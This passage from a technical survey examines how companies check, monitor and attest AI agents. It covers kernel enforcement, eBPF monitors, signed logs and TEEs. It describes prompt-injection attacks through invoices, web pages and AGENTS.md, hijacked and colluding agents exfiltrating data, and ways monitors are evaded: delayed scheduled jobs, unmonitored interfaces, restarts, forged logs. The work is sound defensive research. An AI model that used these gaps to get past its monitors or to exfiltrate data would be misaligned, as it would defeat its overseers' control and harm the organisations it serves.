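Five of the 15 paths escape every design outside the kernel, even when those designs are combined. On these paths, a tool's code uses files or the network directly, traffic goes through a helper program on the same machine, a scheduler runs a job later, a background process continues after its tool call ends, or a tool server sends a request back to the harness. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use the designs with narrow coverage. Only one, ActPlane, enforces rules of this kind in the kernel.

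These figures come from analysis, part of which the researchers tested with their software, guardscope. It replays a fixed set of 15 actions through a real harness. No model takes part, so every run contains the same actions. Seven are tool calls, and the other eight write files, start processes, use credentials or connect directly to the network. Before each run, guardscope submits an action that the rules must refuse, and it continues only if the check refuses it. A separate eBPF sensor records what the kernel carries out. Guardscope compares this record with the check's log to classify each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something other than the policy, such as a network block.

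Harness permissions and a gateway, which was Microsoft's toolkit in this test, together checked all seven tool calls but none of the eight other actions, all of which took effect. ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions and killed one of the seven, but it missed the eighth, a network message, and all seven tool calls. It could have covered more from its position in the kernel, but it had no hooks for those events. Used together, the two sets of controls would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

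The test's actions use only four of the 15 paths, so the table's entries for the other 11 are untested. The researchers compiled the list of paths partly in discussion with two AI models, and it may be incomplete. "Checked" means only that the action passed through a control, whose rules may be badly written. For instance, if the agent launches a program through a tool and waits for it to finish, the paper counts the program as checked, even though the rules may have examined only the command that started it. The sensor's record is accurate only if the kernel has not been compromised.

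The company can close the script's other routes by blocking all network access except through the gateway and keeping the bank credential there. The script then has no direct connection to the bank and no credential to use. In tests by Toyoda and colleagues, such a network block stopped both direct connections that the agent attempted. The script could still damage files on the agent's machine, but every payment would have to pass the 5,000-euro rule.

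### How much the checks help

The best measurements concern agents that make mistakes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested agents on 50 customer-service tasks for a simulated airline. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that its written policy forbids, such as cancelling an ineligible booking. In 78% of the failures with GPT-4o mini, a small model, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

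The researchers added four fixed checks, called gates. Before a tool changes the database, each gate checks the request against the current records and one policy rule. If the request breaks the rule, the gate blocks it and sends the agent the reason. With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 4 to 21). A repetition with three times as many trials gave almost the same improvement. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%. For a stronger model, GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment, and the confidence interval for the gain almost reaches zero. Both models are now old, and a model that proposes fewer forbidden actions would benefit less.

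One gate, which checks whether a booking can be cancelled, accounted for nearly all the gain. It blocked 161 requests, all correctly. The gate for baggage rules blocked 42 requests, of which 40 were legitimate. A deterministic check applies a badly written rule as reliably as a good one. The gates did not help in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules. The success rate there fell slightly, from 62.5% to 57.8%, partly because a bug in the gates blocked corrected requests. The researchers tested the gates on the same tasks they wrote them for, and they did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well.

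There is less evidence about hijacked agents. In one of the airline tasks, the user lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. The lie didn't affect the gate's decision because the gate read the booking record directly. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published test in which attackers adapted their prompt injections to a policy-based check, Progent. Progent withstood the attack, but the test used a single attack template.

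## Monitoring behaviour and detecting anomalies

Some actions never reach the policy check, so companies also monitor their agents by recording what the agents do and looking for signs that something has gone wrong. But a monitor often reacts only after the first harmful step, and its conclusions can be no more reliable than its records.

### From events to a response

A monitor for the invoice agent would work in five stages:

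1. **Events.** The monitor receives a stream of records, called telemetry. One record might show that the harness called the payment tool, another that a process opened a file.
2. **Features.** It condenses the events into things it can compare, such as payments per hour, bytes sent or the set of network addresses contacted.
3. **Baseline or constraint profile.** A baseline describes what the agent usually does, and the monitor learns it from past sessions. A constraint profile lists what the agent's task allows, and someone writes it in advance.
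4. **Score.** Comparing the features with the baseline or profile gives a number or a verdict, such as "minor violation".
5. **Response.** The monitor alerts a person, slows the agent down, suspends it or revokes its credential.

With a baseline, an alarm means only that something unusual happened. The agent's first payment to an honest new supplier might set one off, while the fraudster's 4,900 euros might go unnoticed if the agent often pays sums of that size. With a constraint profile, an alarm means the agent did something its task does not allow, which is easier to act on. But the monitor will miss anything the profile's author forgot to restrict.

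### Two records of the same session

The events can come from the harness or from the kernel. A harness trace contains prompts, model replies and tool calls, so a reviewer can read what the agent was trying to do. Developers often collect these traces with a platform such as Langfuse. But the harness writes the trace itself and records only the steps its developers chose to include.

Kernel events are mostly records of system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data. A monitor can collect them with eBPF. Like a policy check in the kernel, it covers the agent's own scripts and is hard for the agent to disable, but a system call shows little about why the program made it.

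Suppose the hijacked invoice agent runs its script, totals.py, which also schedules a job for later. The two records would differ as follows.

| What happened | Harness trace | Kernel events |
|---|---|---|
| The model read an invoice with hidden instructions | The full text | Encrypted traffic to the model's server |
| The harness ran "python totals.py" | The command and its output | A new process and its arguments |
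| The script opened the credential file | Nothing | The file name and the process |
| The script ordered a payment | Nothing | The bank's network address and a byte count |
| The scheduled job ran an hour later | Nothing | A process that the agent did not start |

In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of record in a test. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and a separate program on the same machine later read the file. Langfuse's trace covered only the agent's own application. Agent-Warden, which uses eBPF, linked the later read to the agent. It marks the agent's process and spreads the mark by fixed rules. A child process inherits the mark, a marked process marks every file it writes, and a process that reads a marked file becomes marked. When a child process ends, its mark passes to its parent.

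Agent-Warden reconstructed the expected chain in all 120 runs, which covered two versions of the software on two types of processor. It slowed a synthetic workload by 0.2% to 3.5%. Every run repeated the same scripted scenario, so the result shows that the tracking works consistently, but not how many real attacks it would catch.

Kernel events alone are rarely enough to judge an action. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds an entry to the file where Linux keeps scheduled jobs. The system calls are the same whether the user asked for a nightly backup or an attacker asked for a way back into the machine.

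### Connecting system calls to intent

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to close this gap by collecting both kinds of information from outside the harness. It attaches eBPF probes to the functions in libraries such as OpenSSL that encrypt and decrypt network traffic. The probes copy the text before encryption or after decryption, so AgentSight gets the prompts and replies without relying on the harness to report them. Other probes record new processes, opened files and network connections.

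AgentSight uses three clues to link a model's reply to the system calls it caused. The process that made the call should descend from the agent's process, the call should come within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and file names, addresses or commands from the reply should reappear in the call. AgentSight then uses a second language model to assess whether the actions in the combined trace fit the agent's stated goal.

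Zheng and colleagues tested this on a coding agent that had to download and build a program. The program's documentation led the agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt made it send an outside server a system file that lists user accounts. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model classified the activity as an attack with high confidence. In separate tests on three programming tasks, recording slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

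This was a single attack, and the paper does not report how often the second model flags harmless sessions. The second model reads text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can try to inject instructions into that model too.

In principle, a combined record could also expose the fraudster's altered payment library, because the model's request contains the figure 1,240 while the text that the library passes to the encryption function contains 49,000. But this would work only if the library still used the encryption function that the probe monitors, and a fraudster who can replace the library can also give it its own encryption code.

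AgentSight fails to link an action to the agent when the action happens much later or in an unrelated process. In one attack that Bao and colleagues staged, the agent writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler starts the script, so the process does not descend from the agent, and the delay is far longer than AgentSight's time window.

AgentLoupe gives each chain of model interactions a number and stores it with the processes, files and connections that the agent affects. When a scheduler opens a script that the agent wrote, the number passes from the file to the new process. In a test, AgentLoupe traced such a script's network connection back to the interaction that had produced the script. It also linked two sessions: an instruction was planted in AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance, during the first, and the agent followed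 it in the second.

Full tracking slowed three programming tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels are missing or wrong, and they warn that labels can spread to too many files and processes. Agent-Warden loses its file labels when the machine restarts because it keeps them in memory, so an attacker can interrupt the tracking by waiting for a restart.

### AEGIS: constraint profiles and signed evidence

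Li and colleagues built AEGIS to defend against hijacked agents, and it covers the whole process from events to response. They designed it for scientific computing clusters, where many users' agents share storage and a program called Slurm assigns jobs to machines.

Before an agent starts, AEGIS loads the agent's constraint profile. The profile specifies which files the agent may use, which network addresses it may contact, how much data it may send, which tools it may run, how much time and memory it may use, and whether it may share data with other agents. Users can write the profile themselves, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the Slurm job number so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.

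A collector on each machine uses eBPF to record six system calls, which cover file access, network connections, outgoing data and program launches. Every second, it assembles an evidence bundle containing the agent's accesses, counts of data read and written, and a hash of the process's state. It signs the bundle and sends it to a central verifier.

The verifier compares the evidence with the profile and returns one of five verdicts, from "compliant" to "critical violation". It also issues random challenges so that a collector cannot delay its reports unnoticed. Because it receives evidence from the whole cluster, it can detect when one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, which may mean they are passing data covertly. It records its decisions in a log that cryptographically chains each entry to the previous one, so later tampering is detectable.

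Depending on the verdict, AEGIS can contain the agent through Slurm by slowing it down, removing its access to shared files, suspending the job, or ending the job and revoking the agent's credentials.

Li and colleagues implemented four attacks: instructions hidden in shared data, malicious text in a temporary folder shared by different users' jobs, a compromised tool, and two agents that cooperate to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. The delay mostly reflects the reporting interval, because each attack began about halfway through a one-second window. With a ten-second interval, the delay rose to five seconds.

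Before detection, the agents had sent out 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That is little data, but an API key can fit in it. Containment starts only after detection and takes further time.

The researchers also replayed the four attacks with parts of AEGIS switched off. The constraints and the check for covert data passing together caught three of the four. Adding an optional layer that searches tool outputs and messages for known injection patterns, called signatures (unrelated to digital signatures), raised this to all four.

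Each of the four attacks accounts for 25 percentage points, so these percentages are better read as counts. Switching off any one of three other checks also let one attack through, and a profile that restricted only file paths caught none. The same team designed the attacks and the checks, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the checks would catch a fifth kind of attack.

AEGIS raised no false alarms on six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total. With so few workflows, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

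Li and colleagues assume that the attacker starts without root (full administrator rights) and that the kernel, the collector and Slurm are trustworthy. They call their method "behavioural attestation", which is easy to confuse with remote attestation. A signed bundle from AEGIS certifies the actions the collector observed, but not the code that performed them.

If the invoice agent ran under AEGIS, the fraudster's altered library could open the same files as the original and send about as much data to the same bank, so the verdict would probably be "compliant", even with an uncompromised kernel. The hijacked agent's payment of 4,900 euros would probably pass too, because it also goes to the bank through the permitted tool.

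### Stopping actions from the kernel

A monitor in or near the kernel can prevent a violation instead of reporting it afterwards. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by some of the researchers behind AgentSight, which Toyoda and colleagues used in their test of kernel enforcement. ActPlane is designed for rules that depend on earlier events, such as "commit code only if the tests have passed since the last edit". It labels processes, files and network endpoints, and when one of these affects another, it passes the labels on. When an action breaks a rule, ActPlane can block it, kill the process or just notify the agent. An agent can add rules for itself but cannot weaken rules that were in force before it started.

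Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 simulated traces of coding work, 114 with a violation and 76 without. It detected 77.2% of the violations, while three defences that work on prompts or tool calls detected 34% to 40%. ActPlane's advantage came mainly from violations inside scripts. It also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant traces, nearly always because a language model had translated the written policy into a rule that was too broad.

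After ActPlane detected a violation, the agent complied in 97.7% of cases if it was told the reason and in 31.4% if it received a generic refusal. The explanation helps an agent that has made a mistake, but there is no reason to expect that a hijacked agent would use it to comply.

A second test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that tempt the agent into unsafe actions. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%). It missed harmful chat messages and file contents, as well as some changes inside other services. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it. A language model had written the rules after reading each task description, which often named the dangerous file or command. With prompt injection, the danger comes from text that arrives later, so rules written this way may fit less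 well. ActPlane increased running times by 1.9% to 8.4%.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, describes a system that runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy. The system traces the command's system calls with the tool strace, works out which data may have moved where, and applies the policy. It makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests only if the policy allows everything. This avoids AEGIS's half-second leak, though the tracing noticeably slowed the researchers' experiments.

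Suppose an agent may upload a status report to an outside site but must not disclose the company's server inventory. It uploads the report, copies the inventory into the same file and uploads the file again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, although the two commands are identical.

System calls do not show exactly which data a program used, so Tether treats anything a process writes as possibly containing anything it has read. Schneider described this kind of stricter substitute for information-flow rules. This approach causes false alarms, for example when the agent searches every file for a word and the search opens a secret one.

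The researchers replayed recorded sessions of coding agents through Tether, which blocked all 344 in-scope attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the attacks and flagged 9.7% of the harmless sessions. With Tether's policy added to its instructions, Auto Mode caught 89.2% of the attacks and flagged 3.5% of the harmless sessions.

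The perfect score covers only cases that are "in scope". It excludes sessions with background processes or database queries, which Tether can only block entirely, and attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as a malicious change to code that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on benchmark sessions, so both the detection and false-alarm rates may be worse on other sessions. They tested Tether against an agent instructed to evade it, again covering only in-scope actions, and over three versions fixed enough gaps to bring the attacker's success rate from 40% to zero.

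### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with good test results can still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a month, of which 10 are bad. The monitor detects 95% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. It will then produce

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alerts, and
- 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100 false alerts.

Only about 9 of the roughly 110 alerts are real. In general, if *p* is the share of bad sessions, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

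*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. In this example, perfect detection would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%.

One person could review 110 alerts a month, which is fewer than four a day. But if the monitor ended every flagged session automatically, it would interrupt about ten harmless sessions for each attack it stopped. At Tether's measured rate of 4.7%, the same company would have about 4,650 harmless sessions blocked each month, or 155 a day. Sistla and colleagues expect most of the sessions Tether blocks in real use to be harmless, citing Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection.

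The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per session. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of actions will flag about 5% of harmless sessions if each session has 50 actions and the errors are independent. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of sessions takes about 3,000 harmless sessions without a single alarm, far more than the six workflows in AEGIS's test.

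### What the kernel's records assume

These monitors do not capture all activity, even when the kernel is uncompromised. For example, a Linux interface called io_uring lets programs read and write data without the usual system calls. Agent-Warden does not record this activity, while Tether blocks the interface.

More fundamentally, all these systems depend on the kernel being uncompromised. Cui and colleagues also trust the eBPF system and the privileged program that loads their probes. Zheng and colleagues exclude attackers who have taken over the kernel or gained permission to load eBPF programs, and Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks on the kernel and escapes from the sandbox. Li and colleagues state that eBPF does not protect against a malicious kernel or an attacker with full privileges on the machine.

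These assumptions are reasonable for an attacker who can only send the invoice agent an email. They fail if the hijacked agent then exploits a bug to gain root, or if a dishonest administrator had root from the start. AEGIS's signatures would not reveal this, because the collector signs whatever events it receives from the kernel.

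## How a compromised runtime falsifies what controls see

None of the monitors described so far is designed to withstand an attacker who controls the kernel. The fraudster who replaced the invoice agent's payment library needs much less access than that to falsify the harness's log, and an insider at the cloud provider can attack from beneath the kernel. How far the company can rely on a record depends on which component writes it and which others could change it.

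### Who can alter each record

A payment of 1,240 euros leaves a record in five places. For each record, the table lists the least access someone would need to falsify it and the lowest component that could alter it.

| Record | Component that writes it | Least access needed to falsify it | Lowest component able to alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness log | Harness | A library inside the harness's process | Hypervisor |
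| Request shown to the policy check | Harness | A library inside the harness's process | Hypervisor |
| Kernel event | Kernel | Administrator rights on the virtual machine | Hypervisor |
| Network record (address, time, bytes sent) | The cloud provider's network equipment | Access to that equipment | The network equipment |
| Bank statement | The bank's payment system | Access to that system | The bank's own machines |

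The hypervisor appears three times because the harness and the kernel both run on it. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, describes an attacker with full control of the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the network and the disks. Firmware and the processor are below the hypervisor and could alter the same records, but a cloud insider is more likely to control the hypervisor.

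Agreement among the first three records is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they would also agree if an altered hypervisor had supplied all three. But nothing on the agent's machine can edit the bank statement.

### Four kinds of falsification

An omission is a missing record of something that happened. The altered library might send a second payment that the harness never logs. Numbering the entries exposes a deleted entry but not one the software never created, because the numbering then has no gap. Kernel records can also have omissions. Fuhriman (2026), in *MITRE's New Framework*, reports tests in which someone had silently disabled the eBPF program that logged system calls, though his company sells a remedy.

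Fabrication is the reverse, where the record describes something that did not happen. An altered harness could log that it checked the payment library's hash and found it correct when it never read the file.

Substitution changes an action after it has been checked but before it runs, as when the altered library changes an approved payment of 1,240 euros to 49,000. The check's record is accurate, and the company is misled only if it treats that record as evidence of what the bank received.

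In a replay, an attacker presents an old, genuine record as a current one. For example, a report signed yesterday with the original library's hash still has a valid signature today, even if the attacker has since replaced the library. A verifier can guard against this by giving records an expiry time, or by sending a random number, called a nonce, that the next report must include. The nonce proves that the machine made the report after receiving the number, but the report can still be false, because altered software can include the nonce too.

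### Why the same records get the same verdict

Suppose the agent's machine is unaltered on Monday and compromised on Tuesday, but a control receives identical records on both days. Because the control bases its verdict on those records, it must reach the same verdict both times, so it either misses Tuesday's compromise or raises a false alarm on Monday. A control that makes random choices might give different verdicts, but the probability of an alarm is the same on both days.

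The argument applies however the control works, whether it is a fixed rule, a statistical baseline or a language model that reads every log line. Certificates are a simple example. *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), an Internet-Draft, points out that a compromised endpoint can still present a valid certificate.

Forged records are often slightly different from genuine ones, and the argument extends to that case. Let *H* be the probability distribution of the records that unaltered machines produce, and *C* the distribution for compromised machines. A control raises an alarm for some set of possible records, *A*. Its false-alarm rate *f* is the probability of *A* under *H*, and its detection rate *d* is the probability of *A* under *C*. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest gap in probability that any set of records can have:

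TV(*H*, *C*) = max over all sets *A* of |*C*(*A*) − *H*(*A*)|.

The control's alarm set is one of these sets, so its gap cannot exceed the largest one:

*d* − *f* ≤ TV(*H*, *C*).

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no records in common. If the distance is 0.02, a control with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most 3% of compromises.

Suppose a forger reproduces genuine logs perfectly in 98% of sessions and leaves an impossible timestamp in the other 2%. A control that looks for impossible timestamps will catch 2% of the forged sessions without any false alarms. To catch more, it must flag logs that unaltered machines also produce. If it flags a random 1% of the ordinary-looking logs, it catches another 0.98% of the forged sessions, for a total of 2.98%.

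A better detector can get closer to the limit but cannot exceed it. To raise the limit, the company needs another record that the attacker has not forged. The hypothetical monitor that caught 95% of bad sessions with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would require a distance of at least 0.949, so its records would have to be very hard to forge.

The distance has to cover everything the control receives, and it can grow over time. If the careless forger has a 2% chance of producing an impossible timestamp in each session, and the slips are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 sessions is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Monitoring is therefore worth continuing even when a single session reveals little. More sessions do not help against perfect forgeries, because the real and forged records still have identical distributions. A company also cannot calculate its own limit, because it does not know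 in advance how well an attacker will forge.

### What signed logs protect

Companies often respond to the risk of forgery by signing their logs or chaining the entries together with hashes. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, worked out how much this can achieve on a machine that an attacker may later take over. Their scheme uses a second machine that the attacker does not control:

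1. When the log starts, the two machines share a secret key, *A*₀.
2. For each new entry, the logging machine computes a hash that covers the entry and the previous hash. It then uses the current key, *A*ⱼ, to compute an authentication code for the result.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = hash(*A*ⱼ), and irretrievably destroys the old key. (The full formula also includes a fixed label.)

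The trusted machine knows *A*₀, so it can calculate every later key and check the whole log. An attacker who takes over the logging machine finds only the current key and cannot calculate earlier keys from it, because the hash function is one-way.

Suppose the fraudster takes over the invoice agent's machine at 14:00. The fraudster can't change the morning's entries without detection. Only write-once hardware or a paper printout would prevent the fraudster from deleting them, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next receives the log. From 14:00 on, the fraudster can write any entries with valid authentication codes. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect these later entries.

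The company could instead send each entry to the trusted machine as soon as the agent's machine creates it. This also protects past entries, and Schneier and Kelsey prefer it where a fast, reliable connection is always available. But the archive will still contain any false entries the agent's machine sends.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a security layer for agents that work across organisations. Its log of signed, chained entries is simpler than Schneier and Kelsey's design and protects less. In a short test, verification caught every change to an existing entry but missed the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing records how long the chain should be. Each organisation also signs all its entries with one long-lived key, so anyone who steals that key can write a different history that passes every check. Schneier and Kelsey's changing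 key prevents this for entries made before the takeover.

### A code check inside the process it checks

Checks on code can fail in the same way as logs. ATI checks the agent's configuration as well as its certificate. Before the model runs, ATI compares the model, a web-search tool and a hash of the system prompt with their approved versions. It hashes only the prompt, and it identifies the tool by its module and function names. In a timing test, comparing the model and tool took 0.2 microseconds, far too little time to hash a file of weights.

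A test of ATI covered 14 kinds of attack in a simulated group of eight organisations. Most attacks were tried 75 times, across five models, five wordings and three repetitions, and a panel of language models judged the outcomes. The configuration check raised the share of attacks stopped from 0% to 100% for a swapped model, from 27% to 100% for an altered system prompt, and from 81% to 100% for a poisoned tool. The substitute model did its job normally, so its behaviour gave no sign of the swap.

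These results are useful against someone who changes the configuration and leaves the check alone. But the check runs in the agent's own process, where altered code can make it return the approved answer, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI cannot guarantee integrity against an adversary who controls the host. The fraudster in the invoice example would not have to forge anything, because ATI does not measure program files, containers or the host, so the check would not cover the altered payment library.

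Nguyen and Husain's software package is designed to let another organisation check the caller. The caller's certificate authority puts the approved model, tool list and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Each request also carries a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiver compares the two. A bank could use this to catch a company's accidental change to its agent's prompt. But the caller's own host produces the report, so a compromised host can sign a false one. The attack tests covered only the simulation, which used a plain comparison without a signed report, and not this package.

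An attack and a legitimate task can also leave identical records when nobody has altered any code. In one attack in ATI, a single request collects a student's private data from two university offices to build a profile. A legitimate task involving both offices looks the same in the records, so a rule that blocked the attack would also block legitimate work. ATI allows both and flags both for a person to review.

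*Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) warns that an adversary may manipulate attestations that cover only a few components. It argues that reliable evidence needs layers, since a check on one component means little if another can falsify the result.

### Moving the verifier to another host

A company can avoid the weakness in ATI's check by running the check on another machine. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) describes such a system for coding agents. The agent works in a sandbox, and a verifier on a separate host takes a snapshot of the code, computes its own hashes of the code and environment, and runs the tests. The verifier then signs a receipt that is valid for at most an hour.

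In Hua's trials, the verifier rejected receipts with altered content, a wrong key or an expired date, as well as receipts for code that had changed since the signing. This last check guards against someone swapping the code after the check but before its result is used. A deliberately faulty change failed, and the repaired version passed. Hua compares the design with Proof-or-Stop, an earlier system that also signs evidence about an agent's work but keeps the key on a single host and assumes that nobody has compromised the program running the checks.

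Running the verifier on a separate machine does not fully isolate it from the agent, because it has to run code and tests that the agent wrote. Hua's records do not document what keeps that code away from the signing key. The checks also share a virtual machine and a system user with the process that publishes the results, and the scheduler holds an administrator token. Hua therefore excludes a compromised scheduler or virtual machine from the threat model. No trial had an agent try to reach the verifier, and one person designed, operated and evaluated the system. The trials support the claim that the verifier rejects invalid receipts, but they provide little evidence on whether an attacker could obtain a valid receipt for bad code.

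### Compilers and hypervisors

The difficulty of checking software from above is much older than AI agents. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, showed that reading a program's source code may not reveal what the program does. A compiler turns source code into the binary file that a machine runs. Thompson altered a C compiler in three steps:

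1. He added code that recognised the Unix login program and inserted a back door, so that the program would also accept a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source could have noticed this.
2. He added code that recognised the compiler's own source. Whenever the altered compiler compiled a new version of itself, it would insert both additions again.
3. He compiled this version, installed the binary and removed both additions from the source.

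From then on, the source code of both the compiler and the login program was clean, yet compiling them still produced the back door. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level checking protects against untrusted code. He added that he could have used an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode instead of a compiler, and that such faults are harder to detect at lower levels of the system.

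Thompson's attack can succeed even when every record is accurate. Suppose the publisher of the invoice agent's payment library unknowingly uses a compiler that inserts a back door. The source passes review, the publisher's signature is valid, and the hash on the company's machine matches the approved one, because the publisher approved the hash of a file that already contained the back door.

One countermeasure is diverse double-compiling, and wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016) collects links about it. An engineer uses a second, independent compiler to build the suspect compiler from its source, then uses the result to build the same source again. If the builds are reproducible, the final file should match the suspect compiler's binary exactly, and a mismatch calls for investigation. The method works because it compares that binary with one the suspect compiler did not produce. It would fail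 if both compilers contained the same back door.

A monitor on the machine it watches can observe a great deal, but an attacker who takes over the operating system can blind it or make it report false data. A monitor on the network is safe from that attacker, but it has to guess from the traffic what is happening inside the machine. In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), Garfinkel and Rosenblum put their monitor outside the virtual machine and let it read the machine's memory, processor registers and disks through the hypervisor, a technique called virtual machine introspection.

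Such a monitor could read the payment library's code from memory without asking the kernel for the file. But the hypervisor gives it only raw bytes. To find the library among them, the monitor needs to know how the operating system inside the virtual machine (the guest) organises its memory, and an attacker who controls that system can change the structures the monitor relies on. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore treat everything from the guest as "tainted". Researchers call the difficulty of interpreting the raw bytes the semantic gap. *SoK*, a review by Jain, Baig and colleagues of twelve years of later work, found that much of the progress on this problem came from trusting the guest's operating system again, which was often the component the monitor was meant to check.

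Introspection also depends on the hypervisor, which Garfinkel and Rosenblum assume is hard to compromise because it is small. They cite two research hypervisors with about 30,000 lines of code each. Introspection is a reasonable defence against a fraudster who breaks in through the invoice agent, but it doesn't protect the company from an insider who already controls the hypervisor, because that insider can alter the monitor or what it reads.

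### Records beyond the runtime's reach

For payments, the company can use the bank statement instead of these records. If the fraudster's library sends 49,000 euros to the wrong account, the statement shows the amount and the account, whatever the harness log contains. The company only has to compare the statement with its purchase orders, which must be stored where the agent can't change them. If the company instead compares the statement with a list of approved invoices on the agent's machine, the fraudster can alter the list to match.

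The comparison happens after the money has left, and it covers only actions that the bank records. If the altered library also copies the company's supplier contracts to an outside server, the bank statement won't show it. The provider's network record might show how many bytes went to an unfamiliar address, but encryption would hide their contents.

Even a complete record of payments would not show which code made them. A payment of 49,000 euros could come from an altered library, a fault in the original harness or an employee who used the agent's credential. Correct payments do not show that the code is unaltered either. If the fraudster's library behaves exactly like the original until the last day of the year, the bank statements before that day will be the same as those of an unaltered agent, and no analysis of them can reveal the library.

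A company that mainly wants to limit its losses can accept this, because it can set a low payment limit at the bank and check the statement every day without knowing which code the agent runs. That is not enough for an auditor who has to confirm that the approved version is running, or for a customer who wants to know before sending confidential data whether the machine will copy it. They need evidence about the code before it has any effects, from a source that altered software cannot imitate, such as hardware that signs measurements of what the machine loads.

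## How remote attestation verifies loaded code

With remote attestation, the bank could receive a hardware-signed hash of the invoice agent's harness and the layers beneath it. The cloud provider's hypervisor could not forge the signed hash because it cannot access the signing key. But the hash would be of little use if the hypervisor could rewrite the agent's memory a moment later. Attestation therefore works best with a trusted execution environment (TEE), which keeps the host's software out of the memory that holds the measured code.

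### What a TEE encloses

TEEs differ in how much software they enclose, and so in the size of their trusted computing base.

| Type | Examples | What it encloses | What has to behave correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process enclave | Intel SGX | Selected parts of one program | The processor, its firmware and the code in the enclave |
| Confidential virtual machine | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The processor, its firmware and everything in the virtual machine, including its kernel |
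| GPU extension | NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | The GPU's memory and computation | The GPU, its firmware and the confidential virtual machine that uses it |

The company could put only the bank credential and the 5,000-euro check in an enclave. The enclave would check and sign the same request, so an altered kernel could not change the amount between the check and the signature. But developers have to split their program to use enclaves, and enclave memory is limited. Forough and colleagues therefore consider SGX suitable for especially sensitive components but cumbersome for a whole agent. A confidential virtual machine can hold the entire harness with few changes, but its trusted computing base then includes a full operating system, whose bugs attackers can still exploit.

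*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's processors protect a virtual machine from the hypervisor. A small separate processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the chip's memory controller. The hypervisor cannot read the key there, so it sees only ciphertext when it reads the machine's memory. The processor also keeps a table of which page belongs to which machine and address, and checks it on memory accesses. This stops the hypervisor from restoring an old page of memory or swapping two pages, which encryption alone would not prevent. When the virtual machine pauses, the processor encrypts the machine's registers too. The hypervisor can still prevent the machine from running.

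SEV-SNP can also divide a virtual machine into four privilege levels. A small service at the highest level can hold secrets that the machine's kernel cannot read, so a kernel bug does not expose everything.

AMD's design requires trust in AMD and in whoever physically holds the running computer. In a cloud, the company that owns the computer usually also runs the hypervisor, so the design protects against that company's software but assumes that its staff will not tamper with the chips. Researchers have shown that this assumption can fail.

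A large model normally runs on a GPU, whose memory lies outside the processor's TEE. With the GPU extension, the GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces its own attestation report, which a verifier has to check along with the confidential virtual machine's. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the system encrypts data on the link between processor and GPU, and on the links between GPUs. If the invoice agent instead uses a model running on another company's servers, a TEE around the harness does not cover the model, and that company would have to attest its own machines.

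### Who sends what to whom

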